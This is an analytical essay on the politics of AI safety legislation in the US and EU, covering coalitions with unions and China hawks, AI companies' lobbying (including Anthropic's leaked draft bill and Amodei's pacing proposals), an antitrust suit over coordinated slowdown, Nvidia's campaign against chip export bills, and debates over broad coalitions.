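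The rules of Congress also partly explain why any coalition finds it easier to block AI legislation than to pass it. The moratorium's opponents needed 51 senators. To pass a safety law outside a budget bill, they would need 60 to end debate, then the approval of the House and the president's signature. Industry has had the same trouble, failing to enact broad preemption despite a friendly White House. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the Take It Down Act of 2025, a federal law against sharing sexual images without consent, including AI fakes, as proof that a broad alliance can pass legislation. But that law had a narrow target and almost no organised opponents, unlike rules for the largest AI companies.

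Because the alliance stopped the moratorium, a smaller group could write SB 53, which supplied language for the federal draft that the alliance opposed a year later. On this evidence, a safety group gains most from unions and populists when it needs to keep the states free to act, and it should expect to do most of the drafting with fewer partners. The danger comes when partners who helped block a measure also get a say over any settlement.

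By mid-September 2026, the House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan was still recruiting supporters and welcomed the backing of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, as part of an effort to "broaden the coalition" (Capitol Releases). In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht forecast deadlock until the November midterm elections and then a better chance of compromise. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and each member of the old alliance would have to decide again whether to fight it.

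## AI companies and national champions as allies

AI companies can offer safety groups technical knowledge and easy access to officials, which unions and populists mostly can't. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how companies use that access to influence American rules on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, campaigning groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

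They showed interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying computing power for it | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
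| Status | Officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, events held jointly with news outlets | 7 |

Only four interviewees named donations and gifts. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, which may differ from how often it changed a law. The list may have prompted some answers, and outsiders can't see most of what happens in private meetings. Wei and colleagues also warn that they did not choose their interviewees at random and that companies' methods may change once rules exist.

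Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed whether companies were using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought AI developers had no reason to seek protection because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters.

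A former congressional staffer said a large company might ask for rules because it wants the law to require what it already does. It would then pay almost nothing extra while its competitors had to catch up.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to the European Union's draft AI Act. That November, when negotiators were close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, as did Germany in Aleph Alpha. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry while in office. He later helped found Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

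Safety advocates were on the other side, but they had a commercial ally in a European association of small technology firms, which wanted duties on the developers of large models. Its members built products on those models, and without such duties they would have been responsible for faults they couldn't inspect.

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers who release a model openly and free of charge can skip most of the documentation, which suited Mistral. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

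At the time, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded that threshold, so the strict duties initially applied only to American companies. Mistral could have gained by siding with safety advocates on this point. Instead, the three governments had opposed any binding duties on models, including those of Mistral's much larger rivals. The most likely reason is that Mistral intended to grow, and a fixed threshold would protect it only while it stayed small. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, had used about twice the threshold amount of computing.

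The case for protecting Mistral also weakened quickly. In February 2024, the company released its best model without making it open and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that France had defended lighter rules in the name of independence from American technology companies.

In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. The same month Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the act's duties on general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Those duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. In 2026 the Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the act's rules on AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit,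 until December 2027 or August 2028. Europe's champions helped to soften the duties on smaller models and, with much of European industry, won some delay, but the duties that matter most to safety advocates survived.

### OpenAI's call for licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license only models above some threshold of capability. OpenAI wrote the same month that companies and open-source projects below such a threshold should not need licences or audits. Marc Andreessen and Bruce Yandle have both treated this kind of proposal as a way to keep out competitors. But a company with that aim would be unlikely to propose exempting start-ups, unless it expected the threshold to fall later.

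OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence against it. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the AI Act's strictest category. Wei and colleagues also observe that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate the most advanced models. In May 2025 Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release powerful AI.

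OpenAI had supported creating a licensing agency, but it opposed SB 1047, the first serious bill that would have bound it. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company, xAI, was training models large enough to fall under it.

The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the weaker successor. This fits the former staffer's account well, because Anthropic had since 2023 been publishing a safety plan like the one the law requires. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Start-ups therefore avoid most of the compliance costs that Anthropic's largest competitors face.

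### Money for the 2026 midterms

Companies and their executives funded both sides of the debate over AI rules before the November 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against strict state AI laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also funded the committee. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had founded that group with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards.

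Anthropic's gift resembles the one in Shogren's model, in which a company that would profit from a rule pays a moral group that already wants it. Anthropic said the group it funded would support transparency rules for companies like itself, which would burden it somewhat, and chip export controls, which would mainly hurt Chinese rivals and Nvidia. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would support both policies, but if the transparency rules were only a small burden, so would a company that wanted to hamper its competitors.

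Some evidence suggests that the money did not buy agreement. In July, Carson's other organisation attacked the FRONTIER Act for preempting state laws indefinitely. In the autumn, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would also override state laws. Comparing these public positions can't show which candidates or proposals would have gone without funding if Anthropic had kept its $20 million.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

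Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The company had sent it to a few congressional offices, so it is unusually good evidence of what companies ask for in private, most of which never becomes public.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds mirror California's (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The imminence requirement could exclude serious risks. For example, a model that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen is dangerous long before anybody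 tries, but the government might struggle to show that an attack was close.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. First, it would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Stanciuc reports that the laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Second, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that it would not have to consider the harm of allowing the model's release.

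Hashim also found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with better provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that do AI research. But it would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models and would never let the Commerce Department set its own standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This is the worst version of Bill B in the earlier worked example, a weaker law that also blocks the stronger one.

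Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the proposals Amodei had published in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June into legislative text, and that it left out some things the company wanted. He admitted that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was unimpressed, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that negotiators treat a bill a company circulates as what the company is asking for.

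Hashim quotes his explanation of the draft, which was that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The company had some reason for this fear, since the government had forced it to withdraw a model in June. Requiring officials to convince a judge protects a developer from an official with a grudge, but it protects a reckless developer equally well.

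### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something considerably tougher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, they are:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
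2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test these models, and the government could block training or release through a defined administrative process.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much stronger model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

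Two of these points, licensed testers and the power to block a model without first going to court, are close to what critics of the October draft had wanted. But the essay is not a bill, and its author can't be held to it when lobbyists start negotiating a bill's wording.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and moved the training of its next model from November to January. The shorter wait would fit a company that thinks a long wait is right but won't bear it alone, but it would also fit one that wants credit for a short wait.

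David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Suppose, hypothetically, that compliance costs $40 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, and twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53's main duties do, the start-up pays nothing, and the burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold. A company with $600 million in revenue pays almost 7 percent of it, about 67 times the share the $40 billion company pays. With an exemption, then, Sacks's argument fails for start-ups but still has force for the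 mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Funding the audits with a fee proportional to each company's revenue would remove most of the problem.

Amodei wrote about "frontier" models, which would leave out most of the custom models that worried Sacks. Safety advocates might disagree with the company here, because many of them, as VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. If advocates persuaded Congress to cover those too, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

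Technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though the largest have used existing rules to their advantage. The paper instead argues against a central regulator because teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and any of them might try to influence the regulator in their favor.

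The waiting period is harder to explain as a barrier to small firms, since it would burden the leaders most. If two covered laboratories are six months apart and each must wait 90 days, they stay about six months apart, while a rival outside the law gains up to 90 days on both. To address this, Amodei proposes combining the domestic rules with chip export controls, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This is close to Conconi's combination of a tax at home and a tariff at the border, which stops the harm from moving abroad. It also means Anthropic is asking for restrictions on its foreign rivals in the same package as restrictions on itself.

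Other laboratories supported limits in more general terms. On the day the essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global agreement. None of them adopted Amodei's five principles, which may be why Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen interpreted the same evidence as an industry begging for rules. In September, Altman and Hassabis had backed Amodei's first essay on pacing, nine days after a trade group that includes OpenAI and Google asked Congress to drop the chip bills. A congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any rules on general-purpose AI, and two European experts thought larger companies may have more control over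 these associations' decisions.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that slow down together may also break the law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement was public. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for companies to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had responded favourably that day.

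*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees about the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs have a good argument under American antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that engineers could not defend a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that competition would make buildings unsafe, so laboratories that had agreed to slow down could hardly defend themselves by saying that speed was dangerous. But the plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement, which is a serious difficulty because three executives' public support for a fourth's essay may not be enough. Amodei's essay helps them somewhat,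 because he writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work without sacrificing the companies' commercial advantage.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). None of the four companies had commented on the suit by the next day. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies which conversations are legally safe, but it would not protect them from a private suit like this one.

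The law does allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would harm other competitors, and the plaintiffs told the court they did not object to this. A slowdown that would be legally risky as a private agreement becomes lawful once Congress requires it. This gives companies a reason to seek out safety groups, since a bill has a better chance if somebody other than the companies is asking for it.

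### Do champions leave when the rules bind them?

If companies only wanted to burden their rivals, they would join safety advocates in supporting rules for foreign or smaller competitors and leave the coalition when a rule applied to the companies themselves.

| Measure | Companies it would bind | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties in the EU AI Act | At first, American ones | Mistral's government allies opposed binding duties for everyone |
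| SB 1047 | The largest American developers | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Musk backed it; Anthropic leaned towards it after changes |
| SB 53 | The same developers, more lightly | Anthropic endorsed it |
| GAIN AI Act | Nvidia and its Chinese customers | Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed it |
| Anthropic's October draft | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Anthropic wrote it, with weaker controls than the FRONTIER Act |

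The GAIN AI Act best fits the idea that companies back regulation when it benefits them, since the cloud companies that supported it stood to gain chips and an exemption. OpenAI's retreat from licensing also fits. Mistral's position doesn't, because it did not back a rule that would at first have burdened only its American rivals. Musk's support for SB 1047 doesn't fit either, although xAI was behind its competitors then and a rule that slowed everyone would have hurt it less.

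Anthropic's record supports the former staffer's explanation better than the cruder one. The company accepts binding rules when it already does most of what they require, and its October draft would have made the burdensome part, an order to stop, hard to obtain. The November plan is the exception, because Anthropic currently does nothing like a 60-day wait or a government veto over training. Whether the company will lobby for those clauses is still unknown.

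Congress may soon provide a clearer test of Anthropic's motives. If the chip bills become law in December, Anthropic will already have much of what it wants against Chinese rivals. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. A company that cared mostly about its competitors would have little left to gain from that bill, and would lobby mainly to weaken the audits and the power to halt a release. Safety groups could ask Anthropic now, while it still wants their help with the chip bills, to say publicly which of those clauses it will defend.

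## What opponents, allies and insiders say about credibility

In September 2025, as the Senate prepared to take up the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia began attacking the bill as the work of "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, so its opinion of the bill's supporters is poor evidence of their reputation. Lawmakers' reaction is better evidence, because Nvidia's attack depended on Republicans abandoning the bill once they associated it with AI safety.

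### The "doomer" campaign

According to the financial news service TheFly's summary of a New York Times article on the campaign by Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz, Nvidia presented the rules as left-wing paranoia, although Republicans had proposed them. Gizmodo reported that Nvidia used the phrase "doomer science fiction" about the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which the company did not want Congress to revive.

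The label had some basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which much of the worry about AI catastrophe began. Reporters had also written that Open Philanthropy paid for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. But the bill's sponsor, Jim Banks, was a leading China hawk who had his own reasons to want fewer chips going to China.

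Banks replied on Steve Bannon's podcast, where he called his proposal an "America First amendment" and said he didn't know how anybody could be against it. This was an effective answer to the charge that the bill was left-wing, but it didn't defend the safety groups.

The label evidently didn't keep the bill out of the Senate's defence package, since the Senate adopted GAIN about a month later. Negotiators left it out of the final bill in December, which looks more like the effect of Nvidia's access to politicians. Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* that Nvidia's chief executive met the president and Republican senators separately on the same day. Huang told reporters afterwards that it was "wise" of lawmakers to back away from GAIN, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against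 AI chip limits*.

The following month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act with support from both parties. In *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026), Bloomberg Government expected the vote to open a rift with the Trump administration. That gave any Republican on the committee who was afraid of looking like a doomer an easy reason to vote no, but only two committee members from either party did. The public record doesn't appear to show any sponsor withdrawing because of the doomer label, though it wouldn't show a senator who quietly decided not to sign on.

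### What Huang conceded in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would support efforts by Congress to limit the types and number of chips that could go to countries such as China. Stepansky (2026) called the company's new measures a pivot for Huang, who had lobbied for years to loosen the restrictions, in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*.

Huang's own testimony went less far. The next day, he told two House committees in writing that national security must set the boundaries on chip sales. But *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he argued against tighter controls in the same five-page statement. Huang wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that within the boundaries America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win", quoted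 in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Under oath, he also said that selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Huang accepted that Congress may set a limit but argued for a looser one, so he is not a convert to tighter controls. He had taken much the same position in December 2025, when he said he supported export controls in general but opposed GAIN.

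Huang conceded more on smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that he no longer denied it and called smuggling a "complex problem". By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, this admission is strong evidence because Huang had good reason to deny smuggling. It also helps the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had based its endorsement of the Chip Security Act on smuggling. The admission confirms that smuggling happens, but it doesn't confirm the fund's figures.

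Nvidia's critics had interests too. Brian Mast, who told reporters that Huang had shown "willful blindness" to national security (Curi 2026, *Willful blindness*), wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act. He and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, published a count of how often Huang had said "I do not recall" (138 times) alongside a call to pass export controls by the end of the year. But Huang's answers were still damaging, and they came during the Megaspeed scandal. In the same week, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Nvidia's general counsel had helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association to protect sales to China.

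House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) linked this to the scandal. Lawmakers who had stopped trusting Nvidia could back the bills without trusting anyone else more, so a safety group that took the bills' progress as proof of its own credibility would probably be wrong.

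### How allies describe the partnership

Allies in Congress rarely describe the partnership. When Tim Scott opened the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Huang, he said the two parties were "of one mind" on national security and mentioned no advocacy group. He also said that the country could neither lose the AI race nor sit it out, according to Hendrix's transcript. The safety advocates who hope to slow American development later would be asking Scott for something close to what he ruled out.

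Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, is closer to the safety groups. She promised to fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. She then set that aside, saying that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. This is a sensible way to hold a coalition together, and with it she also showed every other senator that they can support the chip bills without accepting anything that safety groups believe about AI.

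The hawks have let safety groups join a popular cause but have done little to vouch for them publicly. That could change if a hawk testified for a domestic safety bill and credited the groups with being right about chips.

### The reasons in the safety groups' own words

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, writing that smugglers had diverted an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. It linked these chips to missile simulations by the Chinese military and to the surveillance of Uyghurs. It promised that location checks would work without "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes", and thanked three Republicans and two Democrats by name. Nothing in the endorsement suggests that an AI system itself could cause a catastrophe.

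Carson's statement on GAIN used similar arguments. He called advanced chips "the jet engine" of American AI and said that each one sold abroad was one the country couldn't use for its own research and growth. The table compares such statements with what the same two organisations have written elsewhere.

| Text | Main reasons given | Does it mention severe harm caused by AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Carson and Cass's letter on GAIN (2025) | Scarce chips, competition with China | No |
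| Action fund's endorsement of the Chip Security Act | Smuggling, the Chinese military, surveillance | No |
| Action fund's list of policy priorities | Domestic chipmaking, nonproliferation, whistleblowers | Indirectly |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation on the FRONTIER Act (2026) | Gaps in audits, release of dangerous models | Yes |

Catastrophic risk has therefore mostly disappeared from the public case for the chip bills, though the groups still talk about it on other subjects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors made a safety case for tracking chips. They compared advanced chips to nuclear material and argued that governments should know where they are, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. The fund could have summarized this argument in one sentence of its endorsement.

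The groups had a practical reason to leave it out. For several years, industry lobbyists had argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead in AI, and some lawmakers had toned down their warnings as a result. Supporting a chip bill lets a safety group use concern about China to its advantage. Giving a senator the reason the senator cares about is not dishonest if the group believes it.

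Still, the omission gave Nvidia a chance to embarrass the groups by revealing a motive they hadn't stated. It could also weaken the case for a later deal. If a future president offered China chips in return for inspections of its laboratories, supporters of the offer would find little in these endorsements to show that safety was ever part of the purpose.

Gizmodo quoted Carson's statement on GAIN and wrongly described Americans for Responsible Innovation as "a lobbying group for the AI industry". This was an easy mistake because the statement was about supply, growth and competition. But it is only one case, and a hurried reporter might have made the mistake anyway.

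### A shared policy or a shared slogan

Safety advocates disagree about how far to take this approach. Some want to use every worry about AI, from children's safety to electricity bills, to build support for rules. Others fear "conflationary alliances", an idea the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". Critch had asked people what they meant by the word and got many different answers. He argued that the vagueness suited them, because they could all defend the importance of "consciousness" together without noticing that they meant different things.

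"Safe AI" could work the same way. To a union it may mean that software can't fire people, to a parent that a chatbot won't harm a child, and to a trade hawk that America stays ahead of China. Someone worried about extinction can join all three in demanding it, but a law that does nothing about extinction may satisfy each of the others.

Arnold and Toner made a careful case for common ground in 2024. They wanted people worried about catastrophe, whom they called "doomers" for short, to work with "ethicists", who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. Their idea was to find policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

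- more AI expertise in government, through better pay and faster hiring
- research on how to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent audits, overseen by a body like the one that supervises the auditors of public companies
- public tracking of AI incidents, and disclosure of test results and training data
- clear legal liability for developers of unreasonably dangerous systems

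This mostly avoids conflation, because an audit works the same way whatever people hope it will find. Policies on the list have also made progress since it was written. California now requires incident reports, and Illinois legislators have voted for outside audits. Liability has made the least progress, and the penalties in SB 53 are much smaller than those in SB 1047, so a policy that both camps like can still fail.

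Arnold and Toner thought that hostility between the two camps was leaving technology lobbyists with less opposition. Since then, some of the most visible alliances have been with hawks instead. The action fund's reference to Uyghur surveillance is one point where the chip campaign shares a concern with many ethicists, but a critic of surveillance might reasonably ask why the group objects to it only in China.

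In online debates among safety advocates, sceptics of a broad coalition object mainly that it makes the danger harder to understand. They argue that the measures most likely to prevent a disaster are drastic, such as a limit on how many powerful chips a private person may own, or an international pause negotiated with China. In their view, no politician will accept such measures without grasping some unfamiliar ideas, namely that the laboratories are trying to build systems more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone. Listeners tend to go back to imagining a better chatbot, and the sceptics say that talk of jobs or deepfakes makes this worse, since those problems would exist without superintelligence.

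Defenders of a broad coalition reply that moderate rules would help a great deal. A rule could require a company to consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. The company would get that second opinion whether legislators had voted for the rule to prevent extinction or to protect consumers. On this view, the other worries help build support for a worthwhile rule.

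Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much good moderate rules do. If audits would often stop a dangerous release, it makes sense to accept almost any ally who will vote for them. But if only a pause would be enough, building a large coalition for audits may take years that advocates could have spent explaining the danger. At least one sceptic has said he would feel differently if effective, politically feasible policies existed and lacked only a big enough coalition.

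The evidence from Congress doesn't settle the disagreement between supporters of a broad tent and sceptics. The chip bills came close to passing without anyone persuading senators about superintelligence, which supports the case for a broad tent. But Lori Trahan got involved because of what one AI model could do, which looks more like the understanding the sceptics want. A group can reduce the risk of conflation by insisting that a joint text name the harm, as the June 2026 federal draft did. Partners then have much less room to claim success with something else than they would under a phrase like "human control".

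### Beijing and talks on AI risk

The Chinese government describes the chip bills as economic aggression. After Senate leaders added the three bills to the defence package in July 2026, the embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said that global supply chains result from "the law of the market and the choices of businesses", and that disrupting them "serves no one's interest" (Chow). He told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The embassy would have objected to the bills whoever had supported them, so its objection is little evidence of the standing of safety groups. But the South China Morning Post indexed Chow's article under the names of Carson and his organisation, so a Chinese official could easily find out which American groups were involved.

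The tracking proposal affected Chinese policy before it became law. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors". Nvidia denied that they did. A safety group may see a location check as a step towards inspections that both countries could trust, but the Chinese regulator treated it as a possible spying device. That is an obstacle because an inspection system needs the other side to accept the hardware.

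More encouragingly, chip controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. American controls were already in force when officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Chinese side used the meeting to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry, but that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 also went ahead, about ten weeks after the embassy attacked the Senate package.

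They could still make agreements harder to reach. Beijing has broken off security talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. It could do the same with AI talks, and governments might get less out of any that continue.

None of this shows what part the safety groups played, because Beijing negotiates with the American government, not with nonprofits. The groups' credibility is more at risk in unofficial meetings, where Chinese and Western scientists have drafted joint statements on the dangers of AI. A Chinese researcher may find it awkward to appear beside an organisation that campaigns to deny China chips. It is unclear whether any group has lost a Chinese contact or invitation for that reason. A group that both campaigns for chip controls and attends these meetings could find out by asking its Chinese partners privately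 before it signs another letter.

### Costs on record and costs still predicted

Encode faced questions about its backers after it sided with OpenAI's rival Elon Musk. In December 2024 it asked a federal court to let it support Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for documents about its funding and its work on SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said Musk did not fund the group. An OpenAI executive answered that Encode's intervention on Musk's side had raised fair questions about who was behind it.

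Encode had to spend time and legal effort answering a suspicion that its alliance with an unlikely partner had made plausible. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofit critics, some with no part in the lawsuit, so the alliance can't fully explain the subpoenas. The damage to Encode's standing seems to have been limited. Newsom signed SB 53, and in 2026 Trahan's office quoted Encode's praise to promote the FRONTIER Act.

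An alliance with one party had a clearer effect on policy. Safety advocates worked closely with the Biden administration, which in 2023 ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Some insiders think this alliance made Republicans oppose AI safety itself. A lobbyist for a safety group who met Republican staff in 2025 disagreed. He found that they didn't object to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the new administration's position. He advised endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. Republicans have since sponsored several safety bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that the damage was repairable.

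By contrast, the most serious harms that critics describe are still predictions. Leicht warns that hostile advertisements will scare off politicians who might have proposed a compromise. Critics also predict that hawks will drop safety groups once the chip bills pass, and that Chinese scientists will stop trusting those groups. All three predictions could already be true without anyone outside a few offices knowing.

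Lost funding should be easier to detect, but foundations rarely publish their reasons for declining to renew a grant. Safety groups could improve the evidence with little effort by recording which offices and foreign partners agree to meet them, and comparing the list before and after each new alliance. A group that did this during the fight over the 2026 defence bill would know more about its own credibility than anyone has published so far.
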